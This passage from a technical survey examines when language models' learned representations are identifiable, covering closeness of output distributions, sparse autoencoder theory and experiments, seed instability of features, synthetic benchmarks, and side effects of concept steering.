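Two real language models never have exactly the same distribution. Marconato and colleagues also note that a softmax gives every token a positive probability, so it cannot exactly match text in which some sequences never occur. The theorems are useful in practice only if nearly equal distributions give nearly equivalent representations.

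Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can have dissimilar representations even when the KL divergence between their output distributions is small. Average KL divergence is the natural measure to try because it equals the next-token training loss up to a constant.

The problem comes from unlikely tokens. Suppose one token has almost all the probability, a second has 10⁻⁶ and a third has 10⁻⁹. Swapping the last two probabilities changes the log-ratio of the second token to the third from 6.9 to −6.9, but the KL divergence between the original and swapped distributions is only about 0.000007. The proof of linear identifiability treats all log-ratios alike, however rare the tokens, but KL divergence weights each token by its probability.

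Nielsen and colleagues turn this into a construction. In the first model, all unembeddings have length ρ. The second model assigns the same unembeddings to different tokens, then moves each embedding so that it keeps its angle to the unembedding of its most likely token. As ρ grows, both models become certain of the same token in every context, but the embeddings stay where they are:

| Length ρ | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
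|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

So when each input has one correct label, two models can come arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss and still have unrelated representations. Something similar happened when the team trained image classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10. In one run the cluster of trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another between cars and horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. However, the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1, so their output distributions differed even though they performed about equally well.

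On simulated data, wider networks learned more similar representations, so the worst case may be less common in large models.

### Distances that do give a guarantee

To guarantee that two models have similar representations, a distance must also count differences on unlikely tokens. The 2025 paper uses the log-likelihood variance distance, which rescales the two models' log-probabilities, measures how much their difference varies across inputs and across tokens, and takes the largest value. If this distance is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2dε, where d is the embedding's dimension. A dissimilarity of 1 is already high, so for a 4,096-dimensional embedding the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00012.

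A simpler distance appears in a follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. The logits are the scores f(x)·g(y) before the softmax, shifted so that their mean is zero for each context. If u(x) and u′(x) are the two models' vectors of logits, the squared distance is

D² = E‖u(x) − u′(x)‖²

and the mean canonical correlation of the embeddings is at least

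1 − D²/(dμ)

where μ is the d-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the logits. A small D therefore guarantees nearly linear agreement, unless the logits hardly vary in one of the d directions. A second theorem covers concepts: if a linear probe can read a concept from one model, a probe on the other model can match it with an error at most proportional to D².

KL divergence bounds D only if no token is too unlikely. If both models give every token a probability of at least τ, then D² is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million.

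The difference matters for distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. Nielsen and colleagues trained students to match either the teacher's probabilities, using KL divergence, or its logits, using D²:

| Data set | Students match | Accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 7 classes | Probabilities | 99.9% | 0.58 |
| Simulated, 7 classes | Logits | 99.9% | 1.00 |
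| CIFAR-100 photographs | Probabilities | 48.0% | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Logits | 49.3% | 0.76 |

On a third data set, of synthetic bird images, linear probes could recover attributes such as crest colour from the teacher. The same probes were barely better than chance on students trained with KL divergence. On students trained to match logits using absolute rather than squared differences, the probes were 17 percentage points less accurate than on the teacher.

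Some of this advantage may come from better training. On the simulated data and the bird data, the students that matched logits also reached a lower KL divergence than the students trained to minimise it. None of the experiments used language models.

### Measurements on open-weight models

*Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) gives evidence on how close to linear the relationship between real language models is. It fits a linear map, plus a constant, from one model's final hidden states to another's, then passes the mapped states through the second model's unchanged output layer. The table shows accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where guessing would score about 25%.

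| Hidden states from | Output layer from | First model alone | Second model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3-8B | 70% | 58% | 68% |
| Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 70% | 48% |
| Llama3-8B | Llama3.2-1B | 58% | 42% | 58% |
| Llama3.2-1B | Llama3-8B | 42% | 58% | 36% |

A linear map preserved most of the information needed for the first model's answers, especially when the first model was stronger. But the models' scores differ, so their distributions differ too, and they cannot be exactly linearly equivalent. Choosing among four letters also tests only a small part of the output.

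Writing whole answers is harder, and the combined models managed it for only some pairs. Across 34 pairs, text quality correlated strongly (0.90) with how often the two models split text into the same tokens. This fits the theory, which assumes a shared vocabulary. Quality was poor whenever the hidden states came from a model with fewer than 4 billion parameters. The maps worked only in the last one or two layers.

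Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, tested whether ten models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters agree on which contexts are close together. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88 for distances between next-token distributions and 0.61 for distances between last-layer activations. The lower figure is compatible with linear identifiability, because an invertible linear map can stretch some directions and change which contexts are close even when it leaves every probability the same. A direct test would have to fit the best linear map before comparing the activations.

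## Sparse autoencoders on model activations

Next-token training determines a language model's last-layer representation only up to a linear map, so there is no reason to expect single coordinates to correspond to concepts. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for directions that do. An SAE reconstructs each activation vector from one layer of a trained model as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A given piece of text involves only a few of the concepts a model can represent, so researchers hope that each learned direction will represent one concept. Sparsity plays the role that independence plays in ICA. In this literature, a "feature" is a concept variable together with its direction in activation space.

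### More concepts than dimensions

A layer with 768 numbers has room for at most 768 perpendicular directions. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so some feature directions overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, survey the conditions under which a decoder can still read the features back. Suppose two features that are never negative share a single number:

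x = f₁ − f₂

If features f₁ and f₂ are rarely active together, we can decode them by taking the positive part of x as f₁ and the negative part as f₂. This fails only when both are active. For example, f₁ = 3 and f₂ = 1 give x = 3 − 1 = 2, which decodes to f₁ = 2 and f₂ = 0. As the features become rarer, the share of variance that this decoder misses goes to zero, whereas every linear decoder misses at least half.

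The same contrast holds for wider layers. A single linear map needs a width that grows almost as fast as k² to read back any combination of k active features, whereas a method that searches for a sparse explanation of x needs a width proportional to k, apart from a logarithmic factor.

A single neuron can respond to several unrelated features even without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that this happens when the feature directions are perpendicular to each other but rotated away from the neurons. Another rotation would then separate the features, but no linear map can do so when there are more features than dimensions.

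### The training objective

Let x now be an activation vector. An SAE computes a code z and a reconstruction x̂:

z = σ(W(x − b))
x̂ = Dz + b

The columns of D are the dictionary directions, and there are many more of them than there are numbers in x. The function σ makes most entries of z zero. The original design uses a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

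where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the code. This penalty encourages sparsity but also makes the active entries too small. A TopK SAE instead keeps only the k largest entries and needs no penalty.

Most theorems in earlier sections require an injective mixing function. Here the mixing is linear but not injective, because it maps many features into fewer dimensions. Sparsity has to compensate for the lack of injectivity, which raises two separate questions: whether each activation has only one sparse code when the dictionary is known, and whether the activations determine the dictionary.

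### Unique codes for a known dictionary

The spark of a dictionary D is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2k, an activation has at most one code with k or fewer nonzero entries. To see why, suppose that two such codes z and z′ give the same activation. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. If the codes differed, 2k or fewer columns would be linearly dependent. This contradicts the assumption that the spark is greater than 2k, so z = z′.

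Take three directions in the plane:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (1, 1)/√2

Any two of them are independent, but all three together are dependent, so the spark is 3. That is enough when only one feature is active at a time. If two features may be active, the condition requires a spark above 4, and uniqueness fails:

(1, 1) = d₁ + d₂ = √2 d₃

The activation (1, 1) has two codes, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, √2). Suppose d₁ stands for French, d₂ for legal writing and d₃ for recipes. We cannot tell from the activation whether the text is a French legal document or a recipe. The penalty ‖z‖₁ is smaller for the recipe code (√2 rather than 2), so minimising it selects the recipe, but this choice comes from the objective and may be wrong.

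Higher dimensions leave much more room. Randomly chosen directions in 768 dimensions have a spark of 769 with probability one, so codes with up to 384 active features are unique. However, this assumes perfect reconstruction. If some columns are almost dependent, a tiny error in x̂ can hide a completely different code. A stronger condition, the restricted isometry property, excludes this by requiring

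(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for a small δ and every sufficiently sparse z. Nobody can check it exhaustively for a typical SAE, because there are more than 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 active columns from 4,096.

### Sparse concepts behind a supervised encoder

In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) explain why activations should be sparse sums of concept directions by deriving this structure from supervised training. In their model, n latent variables z generate the input through an invertible function, and the label has probabilities softmax(W\*z). The rank r of W\* is the number of independent directions in latent space that affect the label.

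If the encoder's output has at least r coordinates, every optimal encoder has the form

h(z) = Az + ν(z)

where ν(z) never affects the predictions. The proof follows the one for linear identifiability from softmax training, with true log-ratios that are linear in z.

The matrix A usually mixes the latent variables, and if n is greater than r, no linear map can undo the mixing. Suppose that at most k latent variables are nonzero at once, and that the labels depend on z only through A\*z, where A\* has a spark above 2k. Zhou and Klindt prove that A and A\* send the same vectors to zero. The spark depends only on which vectors a matrix sends to zero, so A also has a spark above 2k. Therefore, z is the only code with at most k nonzero entries for the part of h that affects predictions.

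This answers only the question about codes. Reading z from h requires A, and the theorem does not show that the activations determine A. Zhou and Klindt tested whether A can be learned by simulation, so their explanation for the success of SAEs rests partly on experiments. A sparse decoder trained on the true latent variables recovered them almost perfectly. Dictionary learning without access to them reached an MCC of about 0.86 with one active latent variable and notably less with more.

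When the encoder has fewer than r coordinates, the best encoder is nonlinear except in finely tuned cases, so recovery fails outside those cases. In a simulation with r = 8, nonlinear encoders fitted the labels better than linear ones at widths 2, 4 and 6, and both fitted almost perfectly at widths 8 and 10. The proof assumes that the latent variables fill an open region of latent space. Exactly sparse latent variables don't, because each sample has some variables equal to zero, so the theorem does not strictly cover the case SAEs are designed for.

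For a language model, this means comparing the layer's width with the number of independent directions that affect the next token. The number of concepts can be far larger, but only if the process that generated the text already compresses them, and nobody knows whether it does.

Zhou and Klindt also describe a case that needs no SAE. Suppose the latent variables are never negative, follow exponential distributions within each class, and are equal in number to the neurons. If the neurons' outputs also cannot be negative and training favours small activations, each neuron represents one latent variable. This worked in simulations, though slowly, but not when latent variables could be negative. The assumptions rule out superposition.

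### What determines the dictionary

Even independent directions do not guarantee a unique dictionary. Let a and b be perpendicular unit vectors for "dog" and "golden retriever". Every text about golden retrievers is also about dogs, so its activation is a + b, while texts about other dogs give a. Two dictionaries rebuild these activations perfectly:

| Dictionary | Code for other dogs | Code for golden retrievers |
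|---|---|---|
| a and b | One active entry | Two active entries |
| a and (a + b)/√2 | One active entry | One active entry |

The second dictionary is sparser, so training favours it. But its "dog" entry is inactive for golden retrievers. Researchers call this feature absorption.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, give conditions that exclude such cases. They write each activation as a sum of feature directions with coefficients that are never negative, and assume that:

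- Only a small, bounded number of features are active at once.
- An active feature has a large enough coefficient on average.
- No two features occur together often. The share of one feature's occurrences in which another given feature is also active must be far below 1/√n, where n is the number of features.
- Different feature directions are nearly perpendicular.

Under these conditions, the minimal dictionary is unique up to order, scale and a small error. A larger dictionary can still split one of the minimal dictionary's features into several, for instance with separate entries for "dog" in questions and "dog" in stories.

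With n = 16,384 features, the 1/√n limit on co-occurrence is only about 0.8%, whereas "dog" accompanies "golden retriever" 100% of the time. In simulations with 256 features in 48 dimensions, where the limit is 6.25%, recovery dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached it.

Chen and colleagues also designed a training method that adjusts each neuron's bias until the neuron is active on a chosen fraction of inputs. They proved that a simplified version recovers every feature if the features have random directions and are about equally common, and the SAE is wide enough. On a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the full method learned more consistent features than TopK training. The proof covers only the simplified method on idealised data, so it does not show that these consistent features are the ones the language model represents.

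### Features that shrink or vanish

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked out what a simple SAE learns at its lowest possible loss. Their SAE has no biases and no sparsity penalty, and its encoder is the transpose of its decoder. If the overlapping feature directions form opposite pairs or polygons, one optimal dictionary consists of exactly the true directions, but the codes can still be wrong.

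In one example, three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If their values are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The SAE takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and replaces negative results with zero, which gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0. These values reconstruct the activation perfectly, even though the second feature's true value is 1.0 and the third's is 0.8.

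Cui and colleagues prove that full recovery holds in the limit of extreme sparsity, when almost every activation contains at most one feature. If only feature i is active and no two directions have a positive dot product, the code is correct in entry i and zero everywhere else.

The example shows a limit of the activations more than of SAEs. Feature values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activation as 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, so no decoder could distinguish them. Much less information is lost when the feature directions are nearly perpendicular, as Chen and colleagues assume, which is why their theorem allows several active features. As a remedy, Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight in the loss to activation dimensions where more features overlap. This may improve the codes but cannot restore information that the activation does not contain.

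### Stable dictionaries and stable codes

These theorems concern true features, which nobody can observe in a language model. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) instead study statistical identifiability, meaning whether two training runs produce nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign.

They first prove that, for some dictionaries, two different encoders can reconstruct the activations equally well, as with the two codes for (1, 1), so two SAEs can share a dictionary and still disagree on the codes. They then relax the restricted isometry property so that it only has to hold for combinations of features that occur in the data, specifically the union of the features active in any two activations. If two SAEs satisfy this relaxed condition and reconstruct every activation closely, their dictionaries and codes nearly agree,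 and the difference goes to zero with the reconstruction error.

The theorem also requires features to occur in varied enough combinations that, for every feature, two independent activations sometimes share only that feature. This is the same intersection condition that isolated factors in paired images.

Nelson and colleagues made three changes to the TopK SAE. They allowed negative codes, added a penalty that pushes the dictionary towards the relaxed condition, and had the encoder refine its code over five steps. The table shows the results as these changes are added one at a time. "Overlap" is the number of features active in both codes divided by the number active in either, after matching the two dictionaries. The last column gives the average cosine similarity of matched directions.

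| Data | SAE | Reconstruction error | Overlap of codes | Similarity of dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | TopK | 0.447 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| Synthetic | + negative codes | 0.318 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Synthetic | + penalty | 0.318 | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| Synthetic | + multistep encoder | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-160M | + negative codes | 0.177 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
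| Pythia-160M | + penalty | 0.179 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Pythia-160M | + multistep encoder | 0.148 | 0.38 | 0.80 |

The synthetic results are nearly perfect, but the true codes there included negative values, which an ordinary TopK SAE cannot represent. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, allowing negative codes helped most, while the multistep encoder gave the best reconstruction but the least agreement. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to optimisation. Real activations may also not be sparse sums of fixed directions. In addition, an error of 0.148 is far from the limit in which the theorem guarantees agreement.

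### Two seeds, different features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how much ordinary SAEs disagree by training pairs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. They matched features one to one by cosine similarity and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same counterpart with a similarity of at least 0.7.

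Two SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, shared only 30% of their features. For SAEs with 32,768 features on Pythia-160M, the overlap was 42%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of a typical SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. The overlap between seeds was smaller for larger dictionaries and increased with longer training. It was also higher for ReLU SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs.

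Many unshared features still looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatically generated description predicted its activity well. Its counterpart in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. A single training run therefore misses features that a person would recognise.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the training loss. If they are right, the disagreement comes from imperfect training and does not prove that the dictionary is unidentifiable.

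### Shared subspaces

Unstable features may be different descriptions of the same part of activation space. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 96 TopK SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. A feature counted as stable if a similar decoder direction appeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable.

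Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The factor of four roughly compensates for how rarely unstable features are active. Unstable features more often responded to surface details such as fragments of words.

Individual unstable features rarely reappeared in other SAEs, but the main directions of the subspace they spanned in one SAE captured most of the variation among unstable features in the others. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with synthetic data generated from 80 features with generic directions in 32 dimensions and 20 features confined to a shared plane. The SAEs consistently recovered the 80 generic features, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time because SAEs trained with different seeds learned different directions within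 it.

The plane is identifiable only as a block, not as individual directions. The evidence is weaker for GPT-2 than for the artificial data, because the unstable features in GPT-2 had an effective dimension of about 60% of the activation space. Agreement on such a large subspace is much less informative than agreement on a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that other mechanisms may cause some of the instability.

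With more training, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable features, but they reconstructed activations less accurately at similar sparsity.

### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

With artificial data, researchers can check the features an SAE learns against the true ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once. They gave four kinds of SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity.

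When all features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, as in real activations, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three each recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

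Random directions in 100 dimensions have a spark of 101, so codes with up to 50 active features are unique, and examples in these data rarely have more. TopK succeeded when features were equally common, so those data also contained enough information to find the dictionary. The other designs failed on those data because of how they were built or trained.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real activations while keeping some of the SAEs' parameters at or near random values. One version kept every dictionary direction within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its random starting point. These restricted SAEs explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for fully trained ones. Short descriptions predicted their features' activity with a score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. If SAEs can do nearly as well while staying close to random directions, it is unsurprising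 that different seeds produce different dictionaries.

### A benchmark with correlated features

Human concepts overlap and form hierarchies, unlike independent random features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About 34 features are active at once, and a few are active far more often than the rest. Some are correlated, and 10,880 belong to trees in which a child feature can be active only when its parent is. Features with the same parent are never active together, just as a single animal can't be both a dog and a bird.

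The benchmark treats each learned feature as a detector for the true feature whose direction it matches best. The best design, the Matryoshka SAE, trains nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, which encourages general concepts to come first. It reached an average F1 score of about 0.88. Logistic regression on the same activations, trained with the true labels for the 4,096 most common features, reached 0.97, so a linear classifier could read the information from the activations.

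Reconstruction quality was again a poor predictor of how well an SAE recovered the true features. Matryoshka SAEs matched the features best despite relatively poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose active features one after another, reconstructed best but matched poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit explained more variance but recovered the features less well, because it used accidental overlaps between directions to improve its fit.

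The recommended SAE size for the benchmark is only 4,096 features, on the grounds that real SAEs also have fewer features than the model has concepts. An SAE of this size cannot represent every true feature, so the benchmark's design causes part of the shortfall. The hierarchy also violates the co-occurrence condition of Chen and colleagues. But the true features are linear by construction, so nonlinear concepts cannot explain a failure here.

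### Encoding differences between activations

Sparse shift autoencoders avoid superposition by changing the input. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, train on the difference between the activations of two texts. Two descriptions of a picture frame might differ in colour and texture but agree on shape. If activations are linear in the concepts c, then

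x̃ − x = A(c̃ − c)

and every concept that the two texts share drops out. The method encodes this difference linearly and rebuilds it linearly, while limiting the average number of nonzero entries in the code. It does not need to know which concepts changed.

The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- The activations are linear in the concepts.
- The columns of A for the concepts that ever change are linearly independent, so there can be no more such concepts than activation dimensions.
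- The changes span the whole space of these concepts.
- For every concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged together change all the others, and the sizes of the changes have a continuous distribution.

The first three give linear identifiability. With the last, and with the limit set to the true average number of changes, the code recovers every change up to order and scale.

Suppose there are three concepts and exactly two of them change in each pair, with every choice of two equally likely. The true code then has two nonzero entries. A rival code replaces δ₁, the change in concept one, with δ₁ − δ₂. This entry is zero only if neither concept changes, which never happens here, or if both change by exactly the same amount, which has probability zero. The rival entry is therefore always nonzero, whereas δ₁ is nonzero in only two thirds of pairs, so the average number of nonzero entries rises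 from 2 to 2⅓. Joshi and colleagues prove that any mixing raises the count in this way. If concepts one and two always changed together, the rival code would be no less sparse, and the method could not separate the two concepts.

This theorem requires linearity but, unlike the theorem for paired images, does not require independent concepts or a fixed number of changes. In the experiments, the team replaced the count of nonzero entries with a sum of absolute values and used far more code entries than changing concepts, so the guarantee does not strictly apply. On word pairs with correlated concepts, the method still reached an MCC of 0.90, against at most 0.58 for ordinary SAEs.

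Assuming that the columns are independent avoids the difficulty of superposition. A model may represent a million concepts in a few thousand dimensions, but the columns can be independent only if the pairs vary no more than a few thousand of those concepts. Researchers therefore have to choose pairs in which the concepts of interest change and most others don't, or accept that the assumption fails.

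### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", not a complete list of the features a model uses. Such a decomposition is enough for many purposes. For example, a feature that reliably detects French text is useful even if another training run splits French into two features, and labelled examples can show whether the detector works.

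Other uses of sparse autoencoders depend more on identifiability. Some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model and then check safety properties, such as whether the model ever lies. A dictionary without a deception feature is weak evidence that the model never lies if training with another random seed might have found one. Nelson and colleagues call identifiability a "bare minimum" for research into a model's true mechanisms, because two conflicting accounts cannot both be right.

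Different dictionaries need not conflict, however. Two pairs of directions can span the same plane and both describe it correctly. A claim about the plane then holds for both runs, but a claim about one direction depends on the seed. This supports reporting groups of features where single ones are unstable. It does not justify keeping every unstable feature that has a plausible description. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights also produced features with high-scoring descriptions, but very few of those features were stable across seeds.

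Reproducibility is therefore a useful filter. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, kept the most reproducible ones and trained briefly from those, which gave a more stable SAE with almost the usual reconstruction quality. But runs with different seeds can all make the same error if the training objective favours it. If merging "dog" into "golden retriever" makes the code sparser, every run may learn the same "dog" feature that does not activate for golden retrievers.

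## Testing recovered features against known concepts

Training SAEs with several seeds can show that a feature is reproducible, but not that it matches a concept. Testing the match requires text whose concepts are already known. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Aaron Mueller and colleagues generated such text, then checked which concepts each feature detects and which concepts change when they change the feature.

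### Sentences with four known concepts

The team wrote a grammar that produces English sentences and labels each one for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is labeled active, present, positive and science. They generated 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing.

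Concepts often occur together in ordinary text. To imitate this, the team made training sets in which positive sentiment and science had correlations from 0 to 1. The two were uncorrelated in the test sentences, so a feature that mixed them would score lower.

They ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained several kinds of SAE on the activations. For comparison, they trained linear probes on the concept labels. Each probe was almost perfectly accurate on its own concept and at chance on the others. The activations therefore contain all four concepts in a form that a linear method can separate, so an SAE's poor score cannot be due to missing information.

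The first score was the version of the MCC that pairs each concept with its most correlated feature. Probes beat the SAEs, usually by a wide margin, until the correlation in the training data reached 0.9, when the probes' scores dropped sharply. The team recommends supervised methods to anyone who knows in advance which concepts to look for. Among the unsupervised methods, TopK SAEs and sparse shift autoencoders did best. The scores of sparse shift autoencoders stayed level even at a correlation of 1. The paper says theory predicts this, but the theorem for these autoencoders does not cover concepts that always change together.

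### What the DCI-ES scores measure

A low MCC doesn't show what went wrong. A feature might mix two concepts, or several features might share one. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, give separate scores for these problems. Their method trains a probe to predict each concept from all the features and records Rᵢⱼ, the relative importance of feature i for concept j. The importances for each concept add up to 1. With K concepts and L features, two of the scores are

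Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ, where Pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ
Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Rᵢⱼ log_L Rᵢⱼ

- *Disentanglement* (D) is the average of Dᵢ, weighted by importance. It is 1 if every feature matters for only one concept.
- *Completeness* (C) is the average of Cⱼ. It is 1 if every concept depends on only one feature.
- *Informativeness* (I) is 1 minus the prediction error of a sufficiently flexible probe.
- *Explicitness* (E) is 1 if the simplest probe already predicts as well as any more complex one.

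The S in the name stands for size, the number of concepts divided by the number of features.

Suppose three features have these importances:

| | Tense | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Feature 3 | 0 | 1 |

D is 1, since no feature matters for both concepts. But tense depends on two features, so its completeness is only 0.37, and C is 0.68. For the encoder that rotates two independent variables by 45 degrees, D and C are both 0, because each coordinate matters equally for both variables. I and E are both 1, because a linear probe can undo the rotation.

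Combinations of perfect scores correspond to different kinds of identifiability:

| Scores equal to 1 | Remaining ambiguity |
|---|---|
| I and E | An invertible linear map |
| D, C and I | Order, and a separate invertible function for each variable |
| D, C, I and E | Order and sign, if all variables have variance 1 |

These results require the simplest probe to be linear, and those involving D and C also require as many features as concepts. The importance Rᵢⱼ must also be zero exactly when the probe for concept j ignores feature i. Measures based on average performance can break this rule, because a feature that sometimes helps and sometimes hurts may contribute zero on average.

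### Concepts spread over about ten features

*From Isolation to Entanglement* reports high D, I and E but low C for every SAE it tested. Most features tracked one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. The study estimated how many by training probes that could use only k features. Accuracy levelled off at about ten features for most SAEs, but was still improving at 50 for ReLU SAEs.

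The team concludes that the SAEs identify the concepts up to a linear transformation. This is plausible, but an SAE has far more features than this data set has concepts, so the formal results don't strictly apply. Large representations also tend to score well on I and E. When Eastwood and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders on images with seven factors, increasing the representation from 7 coordinates to 500 raised I from 0.92 to 1.0 and E from 0.71 to 0.93. But size can't fully explain the SAEs' scores, because the language models' original activations also have hundreds or thousands of coordinates and scored lower.

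### Steering one concept moves others

These scores suggest that steering a feature should affect only its own concept, though perhaps weakly, since other features also carry that concept. To test this, the team set the feature most correlated with a concept value, such as "past tense", to five times its maximum activation in training. Probes on the model's last layer then measured how the log-odds of all eleven concept values changed.

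*Selectivity* is the size of the change in the target value divided by the summed sizes of the changes in all the values of the other concepts. *Independence* is the effect of a concept value's own feature on that value divided by the summed effects of the other concepts' features on it. The table gives average scores at two levels of correlation in the training data.

| SAE | Correlation | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
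|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

Steering raised the log-odds of the target, so the features were not too weak. But a selectivity of 0.29 means the seven to nine unrelated values together moved about 3.4 times as much as the target, or roughly 40% as much each on average. Some concepts did much better than others, with best single scores of 1.67 for independence and 1.29 for selectivity.

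When the team steered two features at once, the effect on the target was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects (R² of at least 0.98), so the side effects did not come from interactions between features. Suppose feature A adds 2 to the log-odds of "positive" and 1 to those of "science", while feature B adds 0.5 and 3. Steering both adds 2.5 and 4. The effects are additive, but neither feature is selective, because each one changes both concepts. To show that two features control separate concepts, researchers therefore have to measure the effect of each feature on both concepts.

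Choosing the wrong features does not seem to explain the result either. Dana Arad and colleagues reported in 2025 that features that detect a concept in the input are mostly different from those that control it in the output. Mueller's team therefore repeated the test with features chosen for their effect on the last-layer probes. These features had larger but slightly less selective effects. Steering strength may matter more, since five times a feature's maximum activation is far outside its normal range. The test also covers only four concepts in artificial sentences, and probes only approximate what the model would write.

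Other studies also find side effects. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) steers with the vector for a general concept on texts about a narrower one and measures the effect on 136 mathematical concepts. The steered concept moved more than unrelated ones on average, but its median rank among the 136 was only 17th to 48th. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) combines eleven kinds of side effect into one score. No activation-editing method had a uniformly better trade-off between effect and side effects than asking for the concept in the prompt.

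Many reports on steering omit side effects. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which adding harmful intent to questions cut a model's accuracy to 48.1%, and steering against one refusal feature restored it to 93%. The report included no broad test of what else the steering changed. Shi and colleagues distinguish concepts that researchers can steer selectively from concepts that a model encodes but that are entangled with others, and researchers can't determine which kind they have by testing only the target concept.

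### When the scores mislead

In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi and colleagues ask when scores such as the MCC and D can be trusted. They classify settings along two axes. The first is whether the true variables are independent, correlated, or linked by an exact rule. In a simple circuit, for example, temperature fixes the resistance, and resistance and current together fix the voltage, so only two of these four variables can vary freely. The second axis is whether the encoder recovers the variables one by one, mixes them, drops some, or spreads them over extra coordinates.

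All the encoders were constructed by formula, so a wrong score had to come from the metric and not from poor training. The table shows some of these failures.

| Encoder | What it recovers | Misleading score |
|---|---|---|
| Mixes highly correlated variables linearly | The variables, up to a linear map | MCC up to 0.97 |
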